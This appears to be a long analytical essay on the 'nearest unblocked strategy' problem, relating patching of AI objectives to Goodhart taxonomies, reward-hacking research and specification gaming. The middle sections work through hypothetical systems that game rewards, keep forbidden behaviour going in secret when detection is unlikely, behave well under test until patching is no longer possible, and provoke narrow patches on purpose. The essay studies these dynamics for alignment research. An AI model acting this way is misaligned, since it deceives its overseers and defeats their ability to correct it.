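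If the scores are normal, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. Writing μ for the means and σ for the standard deviations, with c for correct and w for wrong, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* drops to about 7. Yudkowsky's ten options fit the same pattern. Their means are 30 apart and their standard deviations 98 apart, so n* is about 1.

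Yano and colleagues then used six real reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a decline in accuracy are common but not universal. If the scores of correct answers vary more, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. In some of the real data, accuracy didn't decline but rose more slowly or leveled off.

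Other work on best-of-n also finds declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey similar declines in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. They call the eventual drop in quality "a structural guarantee", meaning that it must happen whenever a system optimizes a simplified objective hard enough. The results of Yano and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for problems with checkable answers.

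### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

A different approach is to ask which proxies could never do harm, no matter how hard or by what route a system optimizes them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) answers this for reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions, and a stochastic policy may pick them at random. A proxy U is hackable if, for some pair of policies, U ranks the first higher and V ranks the second higher. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising U may leave V unchanged but can never lower it.

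*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot's choice of rooms involves no chance.

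If the robot can randomize, the second proxy fails too. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic, while another has a 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen and a 10% chance of cleaning nothing. The first policy has a U of 1 and a V of 1. The second has a U of 0.9 and a V of 1.8, so U and V rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary stochastic policies (those that depend only on the current situation), U and V are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so U and V each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

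A hackable proxy need not lead to harm in practice, because the pair of policies that makes it hackable may include one that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even if its owner would prefer that to clean dishes.

Their theorem also applies to patched proxies. However many patches a proxy has, it misorders some pair of policies unless it is constant or ranks every policy as V does. But designers can't use the theorem to predict which misordered pair the system will reach, or whether the next bad behaviour will resemble the last.

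*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines "Goodharting" more narrowly, as reward gaming in which further optimization of U first raises V and then lowers it. The paper measures Goodharting by how far V ends up below its peak. A robot arm that learned to flip its block without ever getting better at stacking would be gaming its reward but not Goodharting.

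Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small artificial environments. That percentage depends on how they generated the tasks, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it does show that a drop is common and not inevitable.

Their explanation uses the same geometry. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. If the directions of U and V are less than 90 degrees apart, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of U will also raise V at first. When it hits a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises U, and that direction may lower V.

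Whether maximizing a proxy lowers V also depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses an earlier model in which a proxy leaves out some of the things people value, and maximizing it drives all of those things to their lowest possible level. In Neth's example, V is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy gives a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0, so V is about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each (V = 6) and a small gain for one that began with 2 of each (V = 4).

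### Changing the pressure or changing the proxy

In all of these cases, U stays the same while optimization pressure increases. When designers patch, they change U, and the pressure can stay the same. This difference is visible in the scores.

When a system searches more widely with a fixed proxy, the highest U it finds can rise but cannot fall. If designers only subtract penalties from a fixed set of options, the highest U cannot rise, because no option scores more than it did before. In the worked example with all five options available from the start, the winning score fell with every patch.

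The substitute behaviour can therefore have an unremarkable score. Once heroin is blocked, the system chooses cocaine, which has a lower score than the designers have already seen from heroin. An extremal effect happens because the search reaches scores at which nobody has checked the relation between U and V. The switch to cocaine can be explained without such an effect, because cocaine was always a bad option with a fairly high score, and heroin had scored higher.

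Overoptimizing a proxy and the nearest unblocked strategy problem can each occur without the other. Gao and colleagues found their peaks and declines with proxies that nobody patched. The move from heroin to cocaine requires only a penalty on heroin, not a larger search.

The two problems can also involve different kinds of error. In the first example, with independent noise, banning the best of 1,000 candidates would leave the second best, whose expected V is about 2.1 instead of 2.3. The ban achieves nothing, but it doesn't expose a related fault either.

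A nearest unblocked strategy needs an error that the banned option and its replacement share, and the errors in Yudkowsky's ten options are separate. The ten options look more like a patching cycle because, on average, about 1.9 of the five bad options outscore the best good one, so designers who banned each bad winner would need about two bans. But the second bad option wins through its own lucky error, and if the designers estimated everything again, a different option would probably come out on top. Measuring the happiness score of heroin again would put heroin back on top, with cocaine close behind, because both drugs do what the criterion scores highly.

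### Where the two coincide

A patched proxy stays fixed until the next patch, so a system that becomes more capable in the meantime can overoptimize it like any other proxy. Some cases fit both descriptions. Ngo and colleagues imagined a system that searches through many ways to make money until some of them pass its flawed test of honesty. This can be described as finding a strategy that the constraint fails to block, or as overoptimizing a single proxy made up of the goal and the constraint. The plan to alter people's brains is closer to overoptimization because it needed no patch to win.

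Retraining a reward model lies somewhere between the two. Developers often collect new human judgements during training and replace the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if developers use k proxies in succession, each for an equal share of the distance d. Each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the k stages add up to

V = d(a − b log d + b log k)

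If a and b stay the same for each new proxy and the distances add up, replacing the proxy therefore adds b d log k to the final V. Going from two proxies to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

Patching and retraining on new judgements both change the proxy in response to what the system has done. But retraining can correct the scores of many kinds of answer at once, including answers with faults that nobody has named.

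The overlap is greatest when designers repair a proxy by adding what it left out. Suppose Neth's example had a third valued feature, such as knowledge, with the same limit on resources, and the world started with 2.5 of each feature, for a V of 7.5. In the model, the resources a feature uses double with every extra unit of it. Maximizing happiness alone lowers V to about 4.2. The designers notice the lack of beauty and add it to the proxy. Maximizing both gives a V of about 6.5, still below the start, because knowledge is now at zero. When they add knowledge too, V rises to about 8.2, the highest possible.

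The first two rounds are both overoptimization, and the sequence is a patching cycle in which the system keeps sacrificing whatever the proxy omits. Patching works here because the original proxy omitted only two features. If there were many valued features, most of them unknown to the designers, the same method would leave at least one at zero after every round.

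## Is it a case of adversarial Goodhart?

Patching can look like a contest between the designers and the system. Adversarial Goodhart, unlike overoptimization, requires a second agent with different goals. Whether a patched system counts as such an agent depends on how it treats the patch and whether it accounts for what the designers will do next.

### A second agent who knows the metric

In Garrabrant's original version, the other agent has its own goal, W, and competes for resources with the people who want V, so more W tends to mean less V. If the agent knows that these people select by the proxy U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, and high U then stops coinciding with high V. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height if they know that scouts select for it.

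Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" for whoever sets the metric, and they divide the adversarial cases into two families. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts for its own reasons, knowing that the regulator will later use the metric to select. In a cobra effect, the regulator changes the agent's goal by offering an incentive tied to the metric.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives an example of misalignment from the electricity market. Some grids use a known formula to set production and prices. A company that owns power plants or lines can time its maintenance so that the formula produces prices the company likes, as Enron legally did. The company can plan this because it knows in advance how the grid will optimize.

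The main model of misalignment takes its name from Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face. With V and U for the regulator's goal and metric, and W for the agent's goal, the model is:

- U = V + X
- S = W · X

X is whatever raises the metric without serving the regulator's goal. After seeing the regulator's choice of U, the agent uses the score S to choose which options to put forward.

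S is the product of W and X, so it is high when both are high and also when both are very negative. If X averages zero and is independent of W, S and W are uncorrelated across all the options. But the regulator rejects most options with a negative X, because they have a low U. Among the options it keeps, a high S usually comes with a high W. If V, W and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regulator keeps the top 10% by U, the correlation between S and W rises from 0 to about 0.85. Manheim calls the agent's choice of score "purely parasitic", since it works only because of the regulator's selection.

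A reader of *New paper expanding on the Goodhart taxonomy*, the LessWrong post that announced Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, suggested a case that fits this model. A grant-maker who wants practical applications prioritizes proposals that promise them. Researchers who care only about theory promise applications in their proposals and then pursue the theory. Here X is the exaggeration in a proposal and W is its theoretical interest. A heavily exaggerated proposal can pass the grant-maker's threshold with few real applications behind it.

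The reader classed this as adversarial misalignment, which seems right if the researchers already wanted to do theory and the grant only pays for it. But a grant is also an incentive, and if the money itself makes people want to promise applications, the case is closer to a cobra effect.

### The cobra effect

The name "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant consider historically doubtful. The British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward. The result was more cobras than before.

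The model for the agent's goal is simple:

new W = old W + U

The agent keeps its original goal, but now it also wants a high U because the regulator pays for it. In the story, U is the number of dead cobras that people hand in. Nobody bred cobras before the reward existed, so this number would have been a fair measure of how many wild cobras people had killed. The reward gave people a reason to breed cobras and hand those in too.

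Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect and describe it as a form of causal Goodhart. The relevant causal form is metric manipulation, in which someone raises U directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters pupils' marks. The classification depends on who acts and why, as well as on what happens to the marks. If the teacher is the one who wanted the marks to measure learning, the effect is causal and involves nobody else. If a school authority pays the teacher according to the marks, the same act is part of a cobra effect.

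Garrabrant distinguishes causal effects from the other types by a test: causal effects disappear when people select for a high U instead of causing it. Someone who looks for classes that already have high marks will probably find classes that learned a lot, as long as nobody has altered the marks.

In a non-causal cobra effect, the regulator again offers an incentive, but the agent responds only by selecting. One possible example is an employer who pays a recruiter according to the test score of the person hired. The recruiter tests 1,000 people instead of ten and puts forward the one with the highest score. Nobody has tampered with a score, but the top scorer's result now reflects more luck, which worsens the regressional effect for the employer.

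### If the patch is part of the goal

In Yudkowsky's happiness story, the system subtracts 100 points for giving heroin, just as it adds points for happiness. It has no reason to give heroin secretly, because a secret dose would lose it the same 100 points.

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) uses this feature to distinguish the AI case from the standard form of Goodhart's law, which he describes as a principal–agent problem, where one party relies on another whose interests differ. A company's owner and its manager both know roughly that the owner wants the company to succeed. Success is hard to measure, so the owner rewards the manager for a high share price to bring the manager's interests closer to the owner's. With an AI, V is hard to define, and U is the AI's own motivation instead of a check on it.

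Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point each turn. It runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a 100-point penalty for running over babies, and the robot runs over some vases instead. Its only goal is its score, which doesn't include vases, so it isn't trying to get around the designers' wishes.

A neutral search for a high U needs no knowledge of V, whereas an evil genie would have to know what people really wanted in order to give them as little of it as possible. An observer may still mistake the search for an evil genie because, as Yudkowsky points out, it also ends up at the loopholes.

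The two would also behave differently in the worked example. Suppose the five options from chores to paying people are all available and the designers have banned heroin. A neutral optimizer would choose cocaine, which has the highest remaining U, at 55. A spiteful one that obeyed the ban would pay people to give the drug, which has the lowest remaining V, at −95.

The system's goal U differs from the designers' goal V, but that alone doesn't make it an adversary. If it did, every AI with a slightly wrong score would be one, including an AI that has never had a patch. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of misalignment also requires the agent to act knowing that the regulator will select by the metric, and the robot on the grid doesn't need to know that.

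### If the patch is an outside penalty

Now suppose the system keeps its old goal and treats the patch as something other people impose. A company that dislikes a new regulation is in this position, and so was Lenat, who still wanted to win after the tournament directors changed the rules.

The difference is easy to miss in the equations, because Yudkowsky's equation for a patch and the equation for the cobra effect both add a term to the optimizer's existing objective. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong's earlier post, distinguishes adding a constraint from modifying the reward but treats the two as similar. That distinction doesn't settle the question either, because a system can comply with a constraint whether or not the constraint is part of its own goal.

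The difference appears when the system can avoid the penalty without giving up the behaviour. In the worked example, heroin has a U of 60 and the patch subtracts 100. If the patch is part of the goal, heroin is always worth −40. If other people impose the penalty only when they catch the system, with probability q, heroin is worth 60 − 100q on average. Cocaine is worth 55 and carries no penalty yet, so the system will go on giving heroin in secret if q is below 5%. Once the designers have put the same penalty on cocaine and the other substitutes, secret heroin beats chores whenever q is below 50%.

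Continuing the forbidden behaviour in secret can therefore avoid an outside penalty, but not an internal one. With perfect detection, the two kinds of penalty lead to the same choice. A switch from heroin to cocaine could result from either.

The cobra effect fits this situation fairly well. One party sets an incentive, and another party with different goals responds in a way the first did not expect. The situation also involves a source of trouble that nobody had noticed because it used to be constant. Before the patch, the system used only heroin, so the amount of heroin was a good measure of how much drugging took place. The patch gives the system a reason to switch to cocaine, so the amount of heroin falls to zero while the drugging continues.

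But the motives differ. The cobra breeders bred cobras only because of the reward. The system gives people cocaine because of its old goal, and the penalty only determines which drug it uses. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a normal cobra effect, the agent changes the unnoticed source "in order to maximize the metric", whereas here the agent changes it to achieve the goal it already had.

A patch that offers a reward can produce exactly the cobra effect. Suppose the designers give the system 20 points for every person certified as drug-free. The system can then produce certificates, which it had no incentive to do before. So the cobra effect precisely describes some responses to patches and closely resembles the rest.

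### If the optimizer expects the next patch

A system can also anticipate patches that its designers haven't written yet. Manheim's definition of adversarial optimization depends on this kind of foresight. The victim doesn't fully know what the opponent can do, and the opponent uses a model of the victim to choose cases that the victim will handle badly.

Manheim's paper uses poker to explain why such situations are complicated. A player with a strong hand may bet low for a while to lure the others into putting more money on the table, a tactic called slow play. The low bets make sense only because of what the player expects the others to do next.

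The worked example can show the same thing over three rounds. Suppose that altering brains, with a U of 200, becomes possible in the third round. If the system gives people heroin in the first round, it gets 60, but the alarmed designers forbid all interference with people's bodies or minds. The system can then only do chores, worth 10 a round, in the remaining two rounds, for a total of 80. If it does chores for the first two rounds instead, the designers see nothing wrong and write no patch, so it can alter people's brains in the third, for a total of 220. A system that considers only the current round therefore starts with heroin, while one that plans ahead starts with chores.

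A system that behaves well during testing because that helps it reach its own goal is a case of adversarial Goodhart in the full sense, since the designers are using good behaviour during testing as a proxy for good behaviour later. For the same reason, Garrabrant counts the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop, as adversarial Goodhart.

This case also looks least like a nearest unblocked strategy. The designers may see no bad behaviour at all until patching is no longer possible, rather than seeing heroin followed by cocaine and then an unlisted drug. A system that planned ahead could also commit a minor offence on purpose, if it expected the designers to respond with a narrow patch that didn't block its real plan.

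A system can plan this way without having started with a secret goal. Even if its score includes every existing patch, it may foresee that a future patch will stop it from doing things the current score rewards. If it cares about what happens in later rounds, it has a reason to prevent that patch. So a neutral optimizer can become an adversary once it can model its designers, even if nobody changes its goal.

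### Manheim's comment on Armstrong's proposal

Manheim directly addresses the relation to the Goodhart types in a comment on Armstrong's post *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*. The comment is about Armstrong's proposal to avoid the problem by giving the AI a best guess at V and an honest account of how wrong that guess may be.

In the grid example, this means telling the robot that babies are only one example of the things it shouldn't crush. The robot might learn that people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as a baby. Running over an object of unknown value then has a one in six chance of losing 10 points. A nine-turn route that crushes two such objects has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3, so the robot will accept a detour of up to three turns to avoid both. According to Armstrong, an owner could not safely do the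 same with a manager, because a more complicated goal gives a better-informed agent more opportunities to misbehave.

Manheim replied that the proposal addresses only one class of Goodhart error, though a critical one, and starts from one bad result of that error, the nearest unblocked strategy. He considered the underlying misspecification closer to extremal and regressional Goodhart, but distinct from both, and called the causal and adversarial types "somewhat far removed". He wrote that causal effects come from mistakes, even if the mistakes are very hard to avoid, and that adversarial effects come from exploiting the other types.

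His 2018 paper takes a similar view, and lists the nearest unblocked strategy among the failures that can happen with a single agent.

The cobra effect is only a partial counterexample to the comment. It is adversarial by Manheim's own classification, and it resembles what happens when a system treats a patch as an outside penalty. But Armstrong was writing about an AI whose proxy is its own motivation. Manheim's placement seems correct for that AI, since it has no second goal. It would be a mistake to extend the placement to every patched optimizer, including companies under regulation and the players in Lenat's tournament.

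Manheim's reason for the placement also applies when an agent gets around an outside penalty. The agent still needs a fault in the penalty, and a neutral optimizer could find the same fault. One model in his 2018 paper shows how an opponent can exploit a fault that would exist without the opponent. The victim chooses the option with the highest estimated value. The opponent wants the opposite of what the victim wants, can see how noisy each estimate is, and steers the victim toward options with noisy estimates.

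In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, one of the five noisy bad ones won about 90% of the time with no opponent involved. An opponent who added five more bad options of the same kind would raise that to about 99%. The effect would still be regressional, but the opponent would have made it worse.

### Is "adversarial" too broad a category?

The problem may be hard to place partly because of the category itself. The LessWrong user Grue_Slinky objected in a list of ideas for posts that "adversarial" seemed too broad to be very useful. Another complaint was that the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically, while the adversarial type is defined in terms of agents. That makes it hard to show that the four types don't overlap.

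In the longer *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Grue_Slinky accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best anyone can do, and thought the adversarial type was a good category that still needed dividing. Grue_Slinky suggested starting with a case where someone with a goal V must delegate to an agent with a goal W, and asking how the agent's incentives can go wrong.

One suggested division separates incentives whose best option is bad from incentives that are badly shaped at some point on the way to the best option. A tax of 10% on incomes up to $100,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income has the second fault. A person who earns exactly $100,000 keeps $90,000, while a person who earns one dollar more keeps about $85,000 and would have to earn almost $106,000 to keep $90,000. People just above the threshold therefore have a strong reason to report slightly less income. They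 end up just outside the range of the higher rate, much as a patched system may end up just outside what the patch covers.

In another of Grue_Slinky's examples, a programmer was training an agent to find its way around a room, where it received many penalties and few rewards. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave at once. It had no goal except the one its programmer gave it. If this agent counts as adversarial, so does the robot that crushed the vases, and the term no longer distinguishes a system that works against its designers from one that follows a badly written score.

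Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had already described the adversarial type as less clear than the others and needing more work. He said his later paper argues that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or a lack of coordination. They need not involve hostility, or even one party delegating to another. In one case from the paper, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

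If Manheim is right, calling a failure adversarial identifies who or what caused it but doesn't explain what was wrong with the proxy. In a patched system, the proxy is flawed because the patch covers only some of the ways of serving the old criterion. This is true whether the system has the patch as part of its goal, treats it as an obstacle, or planned for it.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* goes further and treats the adversarial type as a special case of a changed environment. People learn how U and V are related, but the relation has changed by the time they act on what they learned. The classification is the same whether the change was accidental or caused by someone working against them. The growth of the option space after a patch would also fit this description.

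This account leaves out how likely the change is to do harm. Suppose a patch fails in only one of 1,000 possible situations. A random change has a 0.1% chance of producing that situation. An opponent who can examine all 1,000 and pick any of them will pick that one. A neutral optimizer will also pick it if it has the highest U, so designers can't treat the gap as a 0.1% risk even if they have ruled out hostility.

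## Is it more than specification gaming repeated?

A gap in a patch is a flaw in a specification, and exploiting such a flaw is specification gaming. The nearest unblocked strategy problem may therefore be nothing more than specification gaming that recurs each time designers revise their score. Whether that is right depends on how much of the sequence follows from facts about the individual rounds.

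### The case for the reduction

In the second round of Yudkowsky's happiness story, the AI's score U₂ counts human happiness and subtracts 100 points for giving people heroin. Giving people cocaine earns a high U₂ but isn't what the programmers want, so it meets the definition of specification gaming. The definition applies in the same way to U₃ and U₄, because it doesn't depend on how many times the specification has been revised.

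Many specifications contain a condition that looks like a patch for an earlier failure. In the Lego example, the robot arm earned points for height only while it wasn't touching the block. The researchers may have added this condition because they foresaw an arm holding the block up, or because they had watched one do so. Flipping the block gets around the condition in either case, and people call it specification gaming without knowing which happened.

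Krakovna and colleagues also expected the problem to grow with capability. They argued that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in a specification that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm may end up closer to what the designers intended. They even mentioned rounds of repair, in which people give more feedback to correct a system that exploits errors in a learned reward model.

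Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a more formal version. Developers discover that a system is exploiting its reward, patch the reward model, and then find new gaming somewhere else. Wang and Huang compare this to whack-a-mole and explain it with an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure.

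In the model, the quality of an AI's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The AI divides a limited amount of effort among all N, and the effective weight it gives each dimension is:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

Here w is the designers' weight, r is the evaluation's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the AI never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension and usually puts in less.

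For example, suppose there are three dimensions, every w and r is 1, λ is one half, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Dimensions covered | Effort on the first | Effort on the second | Effort on the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| First and second | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the designers start to evaluate the second dimension, the AI neglects the third more than before. Fixing one fault makes another worse, even though the AI works in exactly the same way throughout.

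This partly supports the view that the problem is just specification gaming repeated. Wang and Huang explain why there will be another failure, but not why it should resemble the last one. The third dimension needn't have anything in common with the second, whereas cocaine shares nearly all the features that made heroin score well.

### A patch is another proxy

Designers can't fully define the bad behaviour they want a patch to exclude, so they write a description as a proxy for it. The description can cover too much, as when a ban on giving people drugs may stop a hospital from using an anaesthetic, or too little, as when a ban on listed drugs misses an unlisted one. Only the second kind of error can raise an optimizer's score, possibly by a lot, so its search tends to find harmful options that the description misses. The patched score is the sum of two proxies, and a search for a high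 total exploits the errors in both.

How often this happens depends on how many harmful options the system can identify. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of missing each harmful option that would otherwise beat the best acceptable one, independently of the others.

| Harmful options that would win | Probability that the patch misses at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

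The patch is equally accurate in every row, but it usually works when the system knows ten such options and almost never works when it knows a thousand. Real errors are correlated, because a patch that misses one unlisted drug will probably miss others too. This makes a patch more likely to miss nothing, but one that does miss something tends to leave several related substitutes.

Readers of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* doubted that patches must be so narrow. One pointed out that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed, and that engineers usually know their systems well enough to write a semi-general patch. Another argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that generalize. A reply accepted this for vases, since "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than "don't break white vases", but gave a case where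 simplicity works against the designers. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the evidence may be to get the button pressed.

The gap varies in size, and in a small enough domain, such as tic-tac-toe on paper, designers can close it completely. The patch then isn't a proxy, and the reduction correctly implies that it will cause no further trouble.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

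In the comments on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, Paul Christiano argued that the mistake comes before any patch. He saw "do X but not Y" as just one kind of ad hoc proxy for our values, and thought such proxies don't look promising in general. In his view, people who want to maximize something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined.

Christiano read the nearest unblocked strategy problem as a reductio, a reason to reject any approach that leads to it. He thought a design that suffered from this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too. He therefore tends to say that he doesn't expect such things to be a problem, while Yudkowsky tends to say that they seem serious. Christiano wasn't sure that the two of them disagreed.

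Yudkowsky also had trouble finding the disagreement. They may have disagreed about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. Christiano might say no because of approval agents, an alternative design in which an AI takes the actions its overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

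Yudkowsky then promised to edit the article to say when the problem emerges, and the conditions are essentially the three preconditions described earlier. This supports the view that the problem is just repeated specification gaming, perhaps more than he intended, because ordinary specification gaming arises under the same conditions and none of them involves a patch.

Christiano's argument doesn't establish the reduction by itself, because failures can share a cause and still differ. For example, bad wiring can cause a fire or a power cut, and rewiring the house would prevent both, but a fire is not a kind of power cut.

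Christiano also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build systems that maximize X with an ad hoc penalty for Y. Researchers have since trained language models on objectives of this form, at least in experiments. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how models learn to exploit flawed training rewards, tests a flat penalty that applies whenever the researchers detect an exploit. Christiano had in mind attempts to define human values, which is a very different task, and a model doesn't necessarily adopt its training reward as a goal. Still, how patched scores behave is now a practical question as well as a reductio.

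### How to recognize a sequence

Specification gaming can happen again and again without any nearest unblocked strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper. In a later experiment, an agent had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. The agent scored 40% on a task that earlier methods had often failed.

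Both cases are specification gaming, and in both the agents avoided a difficult descent. But the Oracle task wasn't created to fix the competition's scoring, and nobody had blocked the earlier tactic.

To identify a nearest unblocked strategy, an observer needs to know two specifications, how the designers got from one to the other, and what the two behaviours have in common. Someone who sees only the plan to give people cocaine can't tell whether it is a first attempt or a substitute for a blocked one. Similarly, nobody could recognize a Ponzi scheme from one payment, because each payment is an ordinary transfer of money.

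Repeated specification gaming doesn't by itself explain why each new failure resembles the last. When heroin is blocked, cocaine comes next because the new score equals the old one outside the patch, and because options that are similar in relevant ways tend to score alike. If designers replaced the score with an unrelated one after every failure, they might get specification gaming every time, but they would have no particular reason to expect the next case to resemble the last. Still, the two facts that explain the resemblance concern ordinary scores, so someone who thinks the problem is only repeated specification gaming can add them without admitting a new mechanism.

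### What patching does to the evidence

In the happiness story, the AI's periods of good behavior don't depend on patches, because it also behaved well before it had thought of heroin. Patches add the misleading record of success seen in the worked example.

Suppose the programmers think their patch is equally likely to cover every harmful drug or only heroin. If heroin is the only drug the AI knows about, it will return to its chores in either case, so its good behaviour should leave the programmers as unsure as before. Programmers who count successes instead might use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful patches, they would be 83% confident in the fifth. But the rule is meant for repeated trials of the same kind, and the next trial may include options that were missing from all the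 earlier ones.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an Alignment Forum post, notes that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again. It argues that we can probably fix AI alignment problems this way too, as long as we can see them. Patching can undermine that condition because it removes the failures designers notice and leaves the others.

As an example, take a system with 100 flaws, all of which show up in every round. Designers have a 90% chance of noticing each of the 50 obvious flaws and a 10% chance of noticing each of the 50 subtle ones, and they remove whatever they notice. On average, this happens:

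| Round | Flaws at the start | Share that are subtle | Flaws noticed and removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 41 | 99% | 4.5 |

Between the first and third rounds, the number of flaws that designers notice falls by 91%, while the total number falls by 59%. Patching has improved the system, but by less than the designers would guess from the flaws they notice.

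A 2001 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, shows how far this can go with a single rule. Wilke and colleagues were studying computer programs that copy themselves and evolve, and wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during it. Evolution doesn't plan, so nothing intended to deceive the researchers. The fast copiers that survived were the ones the test couldn't detect.

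Language models can produce a milder version of this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that exploits found late in a long series of patches often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but appeared to comply more closely with the patches' wording.

Repeated specification gaming by the system doesn't fully explain these cases, because the designers are optimizing too. They keep changing the system until they see no bad behaviour, and they treat seeing none as a proxy for there being none. Subtle flaws survive because the designers don't notice them. This is a familiar Goodhart effect, but the optimizer is the designers' own process, and the proxy differs from the one in any single round.

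### When does the sequence end?

As the worked example showed, a system can fail a second or third time without gaining any new options. But if the set of options is fixed and finite, patching eventually works, provided each patch lowers the scores of only bad options, and by enough. With such patches, failures can continue forever, or resume after the system has settled on good behaviour, only if new options appear.

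*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a related theorem for a method that corrects a proxy reward step by step, using people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the corrected reward agrees with all the preferences collected so far. Under these assumptions, once a correction leaves the system's best policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as a chosen reference policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best available, and a system that later discovers new options may have a different best policy.

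Wang and Huang show how an AI's capabilities can grow faster than its designers' evaluation of them. Their example is an AI that can combine tools. Its quality has at least one dimension for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Designers who can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage tends to zero if evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of that number.

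The proof doesn't involve patches. Someone who wrote a single score for a system with 10 tools and left it unchanged while the system acquired 90 more would have the same trouble. On this point, then, the nearest unblocked strategy problem does reduce to repeated specification gaming, because the growth in tools that restarts a patching cycle also makes unpatched scores fail.

When a sequence ends also depends on the agent, because a stronger searcher may still find exploits in an environment where a weaker one has run out. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same NetHack environment without finding the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more deeply.

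### Patching a score and patching an environment

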